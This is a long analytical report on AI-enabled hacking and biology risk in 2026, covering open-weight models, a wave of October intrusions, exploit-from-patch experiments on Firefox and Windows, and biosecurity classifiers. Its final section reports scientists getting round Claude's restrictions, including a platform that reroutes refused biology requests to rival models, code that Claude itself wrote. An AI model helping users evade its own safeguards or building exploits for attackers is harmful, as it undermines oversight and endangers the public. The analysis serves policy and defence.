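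Mythos Preview was nearly five months old when the weights came out, and newer closed models had moved ahead. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293. The gap was larger on long attacks. The security firm Irregular built 13 scenarios from real incidents. In each scenario, a model had to choose its own route through a network and recover from failed attempts. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment.

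Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve scenarios, and that no open model had finished a whole scenario until Kimi K3 did in August. The sets of scenarios differed, so the fractions are only roughly comparable. Irregular also warned that a success rate may not show how a model succeeded. When it tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model relied on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change by comparison, which it could not do with a company's private software.

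The head start in building an exploit for a single flaw lasted about 143 days. In June, Anthropic had estimated that other companies would take 6 to 12 months to catch up, but Z.ai published its weights in under three. Closed models still had a clear lead on long intrusions at the end of October, so an attacker with little skill who wanted to get through a large company's network had no open substitute for the best of them.

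### Black October

Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026), a German blog post for system administrators, traces the name to 22 October, when an X account listed ten security incidents from a 48-hour period. Other people made their own lists, which mixed break-ins with flaws that nobody was known to have exploited and an administrative failure that involved no attacker. For some of the main cases, the table shows the harm separately from the evidence about AI.

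| Event | Confirmed harm | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the programming language PHP | Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server in one campaign | Researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP; use by the attackers not established |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service for Microsoft 365 customers | Attackers got into at least 162 organisations' accounts | Microsoft blames a group that uses an AI hacking framework |
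| Brotli, a flaw in a common compression component | US authorities listed it among flaws under attack on 27 October | Not established |
| LiteLLM, software for connecting to AI models | A version containing a password stealer was online for about two hours | Not established |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Hackers stole about $6 billion on 29 October | Not established |
| VMware, several flaws, some critical | None known when its owner, Broadcom, published them | Not established |
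| eMudhra, an Indian issuer of website security certificates | None known; weak keys forced browsers to block eight certificates | Not established |

The ConnectWise attack is the best-documented case of attackers using AI. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, a Chinese group that uses ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. The attackers used the backup service's login credentials to sign in to its customers' accounts. Multi-factor authentication did not stop them because it checks people, and these credentials belonged to a program. They tried to break into more than 2,250 organisations, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. The security company Huntress counted 162 successful break-ins among its own customers alone, so the total is probably higher.

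The attribution covers the group and its framework but not which model they used, and such frameworks can often run on different models. The attack also didn't depend on the skill that Anthropic had measured, since stolen credentials let an attacker in without any exploit. AI probably contributed speed and scale here, which many weaker models could have provided. Before attackers could download GLM-5.3, open-source AI agents had already taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, which the research firm Dream described in the week Z.ai announced the model.

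PHP2Shell shows another way AI can contribute to an attack. Researchers used AI to find years-old flaws in PHP, and on 21 October some European governments took their websites offline in response. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to use the flaws since 17 October, four days before the public learned of them. Somebody had therefore found them independently or heard about them early. Much broader attacks began after the fixes and sample attack code became public. In one campaign, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls, including three in an environment with ties to the US government.

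Some of October's harm may therefore have come from defenders finding flaws faster than users could install the fixes. Restricting attackers' models would not prevent this, because attackers can get most of what they need from the published fix and sample code.

The flaws were real, but headlines exaggerated how many people they endangered. Between The Hacks points out that the number of websites running PHP includes many that have installed the fix or that an attacker can't reach. One VMware announcement carried the label "critical" because of its worst flaws, although it also covered a logging fault with a severity score of 2.7 out of 10. Grams IT compared monthly figures for published flaws and for flaws under attack across 2025 and 2026, and concluded on 24 October that the number of published flaws was exceptional but the number under attack was not.

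However, its list of flaws under attack can't show how many organisations each flaw hurt. A PHP flaw counts once whether attackers use it against five companies or five thousand. The post also appeared before the month ended, five days before the Binance theft.

The best evidence on victims comes from a Reuters survey published around the start of December and carried in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Reuters asked 16 companies that respond to break-ins, sell security technology or insure against attacks. Many reported between 30% and 100% more breaches in October than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026. The consultancy Kroll handled 72% more incidents than in October 2025, LevelBlue 60% more and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more. Cisco's count was more than double its average for the year. The Israeli firm Sygnia said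 attacks had tripled and that it had turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as from January to June.

Other firms in the survey saw much less. Sophos and Huntress reported the same number of incidents as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level, and its vice-president Christiaan Beek described the rise as part of "a year-long climb in volume". Beek doubted that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders.

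These companies sell help with break-ins, so they benefit from reports of a surge. Their counts also depend on how many customers they have, and they did not all compare October with the same period. A rise in requests to investigate suspected breaches, such as the threefold one that Google's security company Wiz reported, may partly reflect customers worried by news of Black October. Still, publicity alone doesn't easily explain a rise at most of the surveyed firms, in several countries, so the number of break-ins probably did go up in October.

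None of this shows that GLM-5.3 caused the increase. Reuters reported that experts blamed freely available tools that let AI models carry out long operations with little supervision. That description fits GLM-5.3, but also GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the software used with them. The year-long climb Beek reported began well before August. To connect a break-in to a particular model, investigators would normally need the attacker's own records, because attacks using different models could look identical to the victim and a model running on private hardware leaves no account for a company to inspect.

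### Lambert's claim about April

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued against restricting open models since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called the delay between closed and open models a "total blessing" and put it at 6 to 18 months. He thought cost would limit the danger, because far fewer criminals could afford to run such a model than could download it. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have around 8 trillion parameters, and that running one would take roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors at about $10,000 a day.

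GLM-5.3 weakened that part of Lambert's argument. It matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess for Mythos, and only 40 billion of them are active at a time. Running it privately still takes expensive hardware, so his point holds for a teenager with a laptop, but it is much weaker for a criminal gang that can rent processors for a few days. Lambert had warned that his estimates were rough and that he didn't know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos.

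In early autumn he went further, arguing that GLM-5.3 had by all measures reached the level of ability that had made Mythos alarming, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little had visibly changed. If so, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos Preview leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought a leak would have caused more security incidents but would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. He added that people who warned about open models had made a testable prediction, and that the evidence was going against them.

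Black October began within weeks, and Lambert received what he called a consistent barrage of criticism from readers. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) said that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how people work with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had described a new period of instability without predicting a collapse. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down, and October had mostly brought more work for the companies.

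Some critics told Lambert that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, and he answered with quotations from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had made the much weaker claim that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert thought was closer to right. Wiblin had therefore made the kind of prediction Lambert was disputing, but disproving it would not refute most of the case for Glasswing, because a restriction can be worthwhile if it prevents ordinary break-ins on a large scale.

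Lambert took reports that incident responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working. The Reuters survey, published a month later, makes this look optimistic, because a system that turns victims away has run out of capacity. One American company that had agreed to pay a ransom had to wait because the gang said it was too busy to take the money.

In a separate criticism, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that few criminals are held back by any one task, such as finding an unknown flaw. He thought the larger change would come from agents that criminals run privately to help with every stage of an attack, from getting into a network to staying there and reaching more machines. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already dangerous in June, and it matters much less when an open model matched Mythos Preview. The ConnectWise attack fits Saxe's description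 better than Anthropic's, since it used automation and stolen credentials, not a sophisticated exploit. If he is right, a good part of Black October would have happened whether or not Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 or Anthropic had restricted Mythos.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more worried about the newest models. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. But Lambert also expected an acceleration, though he and Brockman disagreed about how bad it would be.

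### The April that nobody observed

Lambert's argument treats September as evidence of what April would have been like. By September, though, defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with help from Mythos Preview. If those repairs prevented attacks, September was calmer than April would have been, partly because of Glasswing. But September would have looked just as calm if the repairs had prevented nothing, so Lambert's observation doesn't show whether they helped.

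A month was also a short time for harm to become visible, because criminals need time to adopt a new model and victims often discover break-ins late. Even a model that became very harmful by its sixth month would probably cause little visible change in its first.

Black October has the same weakness when used as evidence for the other side. It came after the head start, so it can't show what would have happened without one. The best-documented attacks used stolen credentials or flaws that became public in October. An open-weight Mythos in April would have changed which flaws attackers knew about and when, but the theft of a backup company's credentials might have happened anyway.

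OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 in April did resemble the leak that Lambert imagined. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed. This suggests that wide access to the ability isn't enough to cause disaster within weeks. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards that an attacker with open weights would not have faced, so its release is much weaker evidence about what would happen with a model without them.

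Skilled attackers may also have had less to gain from Mythos than Anthropic's announcement implied. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model, and that the security firm AISLE claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. AISLE sells bug-finding services, so its claim needs outside confirmation, but it did find the OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic. Mozilla's results with Opus 4.6 also suggest that Mythos wasn't needed to find many of these bugs. But Mythos Preview stood out at building attacks from flaws, and the evidence that others could already do that in April is weaker.

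In September, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find new ways into a browser, and Epoch AI used it to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. Both attacks came after months of intensive repair, which counts against the hope that the head start had closed the holes a model of this class could find. They also give Lambert some support, because if browsers were still open to attack then, April may have been less different from September than Glasswing's totals suggest. But nobody knows how many more attempts a successful attack took in September than it would have taken in April, and a browser that takes a day to break into is safer than one that takes an hour.

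Releasing Mythos's weights in April would also have helped some defenders. Organisations outside Glasswing, including most hospitals and volunteer maintainers, could have searched their own code with it four months before GLM-5.3 let them do something similar. But they would have needed hardware to run it and staff to act on its findings. The release would have sent more reports to overloaded open-source maintainers while letting attackers find the same vulnerabilities, so attackers would probably have gained more than defenders in the first months.

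Investigators could narrow the dispute by recovering the attackers' servers, where logs and model files would show which model they used and on which flaws. If the October attackers used GLM-5.3 on flaws that Glasswing's members had already fixed, and succeeded only against machines without the fix, that would be direct evidence that the head start protected people. If they mostly used older models and stolen passwords, Saxe's account would be more plausible than Lambert's or Anthropic's.

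Until such evidence appears, Lambert's word "acceleration" is easier to defend than "fine". Many of the surveyed firms reported increases of 30% to 100%, which is what an acceleration would look like, but Sygnia's tripled caseload is harder to explain that way. An open-weight Mythos in April would probably have brought some of this pressure forward by 143 days, when Firefox and Windows still contained many of the flaws that their makers fixed over the summer.

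## The Firefox experiments on unreleased security fixes

Some of October's attackers worked from fixes that had just become public. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in public code and users receiving it. Developers of open-source programs such as Firefox add a fix to the public code days or weeks before releasing a version that contains it, and users then take time to install that version. Windows code is private, so outsiders can't see a fix until the update ships, and the gap lasts only until users install it.

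Identifying a flaw by comparing a program before and after its fix used to take scarce experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix in 2017. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Most attackers were slow enough that defenders could delay updates and still install them in time.

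For this reason, finding more flaws can help attackers for a while. Finding a flaw in millions of lines of code is much harder than exploiting one after a fix has revealed its location, so an attacker with a mediocre model can use what a better model found. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a post in which Mozilla's Bobby Holley reports signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some fixes for bugs that stronger models found first. The danger ends for each user once the update is installed. In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can get patches to users quickly.

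### Mythos Preview and 18 Firefox fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their study on 8 June 2026, when only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview. They took 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had shipped the fixes in February and March, a median of 19 days after they appeared in its public code. The researchers chose Firefox because its automatic updates, which need only a restart, make it close to the best case for defenders. If attackers can exploit Firefox's patch gap, they can exploit the gap in most other software too.

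Each model received the public change to the code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld Mozilla's private bug report and the test that came with the fix, and gave the model no internet access. The model had to make the old engine crash without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file that the engine could not normally access. The researchers gave each of six models three attempts at each flaw.

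Mythos Preview produced the crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla released the version that fixed the first of these flaws 18 days after the fix became public. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly sold model that the researchers tested with its safeguards off, crashed the engine with 11 flaws and exploited two. Two older Claude models exploited one each, and the others none. In a separate test with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview crashed the engine every time with seven flaws, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so with only one.

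The reported times are the fastest of three attempts, so a typical attempt would be slower or would fail. The researchers also picked out the security fixes in advance, whereas a real attacker must spot them among all the other changes to the code. More importantly, they ran the engine by itself, but in the complete browser an attacker who controls the engine is still inside the sandbox. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that an exploit Claude wrote for another Firefox flaw worked only in a test environment with some browser protections removed. The June study therefore showed that a model could build one stage of a browser attack very quickly.

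The researchers repeated the exercise on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, this time without giving the models the source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them. For eight, it built an exploit that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). No other model completed an exploit. An attacker would already need some access to the machine, so these exploits are also only part of an attack.

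The Windows results cast doubt on the common practice of using Microsoft's exploitability ratings, which reflect what human researchers can do, to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those. A crash is well short of an attack, but the model also took full control through one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

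### GLM-5.3 and six Firefox releases

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers no longer needed a vetted account to try something similar. On 29 October, Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study of whether the open model could attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet released to users. The researchers say they set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

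For each version of Firefox, the model could use only information that was public on the day the version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser and a few simple tools, told it to look for fixes that the released version lacked, and then gave it no further help. Mozilla describes such fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, without mentioning the flaw, but the model identified which ones mattered for security and chose its own targets.

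The goal was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt could run for up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 at the prices companies charge for running the model.

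Even users who installed every Firefox update on release day would have been exposed, because the attack relied on fixes that the newest version did not yet contain. Mozilla replaced these six versions after an average of just under seven days. An attacker who began on release day and finished within 12 to 48 hours would have had about five or six days to use the attack before the next update, and longer against people who updated late.

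The $1,000 price leaves out startup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would have to pay some of that too, but could reuse the results for every later version. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the company's long-standing aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets can afford them. Epoch AI's total, including research costs, is far below such a budget.

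To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed a separate, undisclosed flaw as well as the published fixes. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw unaided in every attempt. Several of the attacks relied on it, so the six successes are not six independent failures of Firefox's defences. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder. But a model that can find such a flaw by itself is a bigger problem for defenders than one that can only use published fixes.

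Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google Chrome the same way, but failed. This is some evidence that Chrome is harder than Firefox for an attacker of this skill. Epoch AI warns against treating it as strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. It pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI planned to publish in early November. The Chrome attack that Anthropic had built with GLM-5.3-Flash relied on flaws that were already public.

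None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but say their work was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. They never had to remove the model's safeguards or run it on their own hardware. A company hosting an open model can screen requests just as the developer of a closed one can, so Z.ai and the others still controlled this safeguard even though the model is open.

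### Steps missing from the laboratory

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with an exploit must still find targets, deliver it and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. They also claim that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiment does not establish this, because skilled researchers had prepared the files, the test machines and the instructions. Epoch AI's team did similar preparation. Neither study shows that criminals have attacked Firefox this way.

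However, writing the exploit was historically the step that depended most on scarce experts. Criminals already know how to lure people to a malicious page, and attackers have carried out the remaining steps quickly against other software. The South Korean news site Digital Today, drawing on Google's M-Trends 2026 report, says attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure. They exploited one in another tool, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Those attackers may not have used AI, and such tools often run on servers an attacker can reach directly, without luring anyone. In August, somebody scanned a security fix ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml posted it, according to KIberblick.

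The missing steps probably do more to reduce the number of people who could carry out an attack like Epoch AI's than to slow down those who can. A gang that already runs malicious websites would need to add the exploit, which the model supplied.

### Which software can update in time

When an exploit takes hours to build, users' safety depends largely on how long a fix takes to reach them. The times below measure different things, and some are the researchers' general descriptions, not measurements.

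| Software | How long a fix takes to reach users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Median of 19 days from public code to release, then a restart | Xiao and colleagues |
| Firefox and Chrome, autumn 2026 | New updates every week | Ament and colleagues |
| Company PCs using Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service | About 7 days to be offered to 90% of machines, forced restart on day 11 | Xiao and colleagues |
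| Company systems in general | Many weeks or months | Xiao and colleagues |
| Routers and phones | Often weeks or months | KIberblick |
| Industrial controls, medical equipment, connected devices | Often fixed maintenance dates, or whenever the manufacturer allows | Xiao and colleagues |

A head start lets defenders publish fixes while few attackers can exploit them quickly. Glasswing's lead over GLM-5.3 lasted about 143 days, enough for roughly 20 weekly browser updates and five monthly Microsoft updates. Even the last Microsoft update, in August, would have forced a restart on well-managed Windows PCs before Z.ai released the model's weights. Five months is therefore long enough for browsers and these PCs to receive the fixes that are ready in that time.

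Most company systems are updated more slowly. A company that takes two months to install an update would have been protected by the end of August only against flaws whose fixes appeared before the end of June. Its administrators would also have had to choose among record numbers of updates, so the benefit of a five-month delay would have depended on whether they installed the important ones first.

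Five months is too short to update much industrial and medical equipment. If a factory can update its controllers only during an annual shutdown, there is a 39% chance that the shutdown falls within a given 143-day period, and even then the factory can install only the fixes that are ready by that date. Delaying the model's release does not help a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Its owner has to disconnect it from the internet, put other protection in front of it or replace it.

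Even for browsers, the head start covers only the flaws that defenders find in time. In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that a new OpenAI model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws after Mozilla had spent months searching the code with other advanced models. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. When those fixes became public, anyone could download a model capable of exploiting some of these flaws, which was not true of the fixes Mozilla published in April.

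The longer-lasting use of the delay was to change how software makers release updates. Anthropic's June study came out 81 days before the likely release date of GLM-5.3's weights and showed what attackers might soon do with fixes. By then Mozilla had moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. But the open model was still faster than that schedule, and Mozilla did not announce its next change until 29 October, two months after the weights came out.

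### Ways to shorten the gap, and their costs

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla now does this for the tests that accompany fixes, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Hiding the fixes too would give attackers much less information, but an open-source project relies on outsiders to read and test its code, and they can't check hidden changes. Secrecy also ends on release day, when attackers can compare the new version with the old one. The Windows experiment shows that a strong model can do this even without the source code.

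Mozilla now plans to publish fixes for the sandbox and fixes for the code that runs inside it in separate periods, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has to find the other unaided. Epoch AI's experiment suggests this would make attacks harder but not stop them, since GLM-5.3 did find a hidden flaw. The plan could also leave users exposed for longer to anyone who already knows about a flaw whose fix has been delayed. Antipov reports that Mozilla doesn't want to slow down its repairs, that the plan requires changes to several development processes, and that Mozilla hasn't announced a start date.

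Releasing updates faster helps more directly. By May, large software makers including Apple, Google and Microsoft were fixing near-record numbers of flaws, releasing patches more often, or both, according to Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026). But the growing number of fixes cancels out some of the gain. Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. If the typical wait before release has fallen from 19 days to seven, about 2.6 times as many unreleased fixes are in public view at any moment as before, and an attacker may need only one.

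Faster updates also leave less time for testing. Browser updates need several days of trials before release, and a company may need longer before installing one, because an update can crash its systems or require it to shut them down. A hospital may delay an update because installing the update would certainly interrupt its work, while an attack is only possible.

Automatic updates remove the user's delay but not the developer's, and a faulty update can reach many machines before anyone notices. These updates also don't reach everyone. Thomas, in *Pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, points out that people who installed Firefox through a Linux distribution must get new versions through that distribution, so they may have to wait for it after Mozilla has finished.

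Administrators who can't update quickly can sometimes block an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program, a technique called virtual patching. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) listed it among proposals for protecting open-source software, along with private development and continuous releases. This gives administrators more time to update, but someone has to write a filter that stops the attack without blocking legitimate traffic.

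Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of exploitable flaws. Developers can rewrite critical parts of their programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, or add protections that defeat a whole class of exploits, as Mozilla did when it redesigned the Firefox sandbox. But rewriting large programs takes much longer than a few months, and it doesn't protect an old factory controller until somebody replaces it.

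## Safeguards against biological weapons since 2025

Delaying misuse by a few months usually helps defenders less in biology than in software. Mozilla can send a fix to millions of browsers within days, but nobody can protect millions of people exposed to a new disease that quickly. A successful biological attack could also do far more damage than most computer break-ins, and nobody could undo that damage. AI companies therefore restricted help with biology earlier than help with hacking, and on weaker evidence of danger.

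### What developers restricted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include measures that block help with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, called the step a precaution. Opus 4 had done so well in tests that Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons.

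OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the agent "High" for biology and chemistry, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but added stricter refusals, classifiers and account monitoring.

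Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out through testing that their models could help someone build a weapon, though neither had shown that its model could. That rule is reasonable when a mistake could kill many people, but it gives the restriction no natural end, because better models will rarely pass such a test again. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible.

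Anthropic has widened what it blocks since 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, explains that the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to help a trained scientist with dangerous research. Its safeguards then mostly blocked material that might help novices recreate known weapons. Anthropic no longer gives an assurance that its newer models are well short of that ability. Claude Fable 5, the public model that passes risky requests to an older one, restricts a wide range of questions about dual-use research, which can serve medicine or weapons.

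This change affects how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Few people without training have a good reason to ask how to make a known weapon, so blocking those requests inconveniences almost nobody. But an expert trying to make a virus more dangerous would often ask the same questions as a vaccine researcher.

### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were answering hard biology questions better than specialists. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. But nobody knew how much such answers would help a beginner carry out an experiment.

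*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this between June and August 2025. The study recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

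In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with doesn't cause disease. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. That difference is very weak evidence on whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

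The results for single tasks slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better in three of the other four tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that made up the work, more people completed the step with AI than without it. AI seems to have helped people start the work and get further with it, but not finish it.

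After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62, which would mean AI more than doubles it. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean about 8.7% with AI, with a range of 4.6% to 15.5%.

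The models ran without classifiers, so these figures also put an upper limit on how much a filter could have helped in mid-2025. A perfect filter would have left beginners like these with the internet but no AI help, lowering their chance of success from perhaps 8.7% to 6.6%.

Participants' reports suggest why AI helped only modestly. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. In the task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

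AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks related to weapons risk. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, they outperformed experts who had only the internet.

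The two studies are consistent if AI supplies most of the knowledge a beginner lacks but little of the manual skill. That balance could change. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than when a novice used them, so novices were getting less out of them than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model.

The trial was probably easier for participants than a real attempt would be for an attacker, because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the AI companies founded. The researchers registered their plans before they saw the results, which makes it easier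 to trust a finding that is convenient for those companies.

The biggest limitation is the age of the models tested. As of October 2026, nobody seemed to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models, so the best evidence about novices is more than a year older than the models the safeguards now cover.

### Scientists who got round Claude's restrictions

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists, or services acting for them, had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It withheld the names and countries of those involved and the details of their work, and said it did not claim they intended harm. All five cases involved people evading Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries.

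In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that could have made a virus more harmful. Such research can also lead to better vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused.

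Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described as a way to reduce over-refusal.

Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on a dangerous influenza virus. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest available. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

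In the remaining cases, the classifiers mostly didn't intervene. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifier let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on toxins that can be medicines or poisons. Anthropic says its classifier allowed this by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm.

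In these cases, the safeguards gained little time against experts. The influenza researcher lost access to the better models for that work, which is a gain if Anthropic is right that the weaker ones contributed little. The platform's customers could use a rival's model within weeks, so the restriction barely delayed them. The toxin researchers lost nothing until Anthropic banned them for evading its regional rules.

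All of this information comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check it because the names are withheld. Anthropic also has a stake in its conclusion that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. But it disclosed several failures of its own filters, which it had no obvious commercial reason to do. It also reported that a 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which makes the problem look smaller than the five cases alone would suggest.

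Anthropic could find these people only because they used a closed model. If a classifier blocks the next researcher and they download an open model instead, no company will see their work.

### How far open models have caught up

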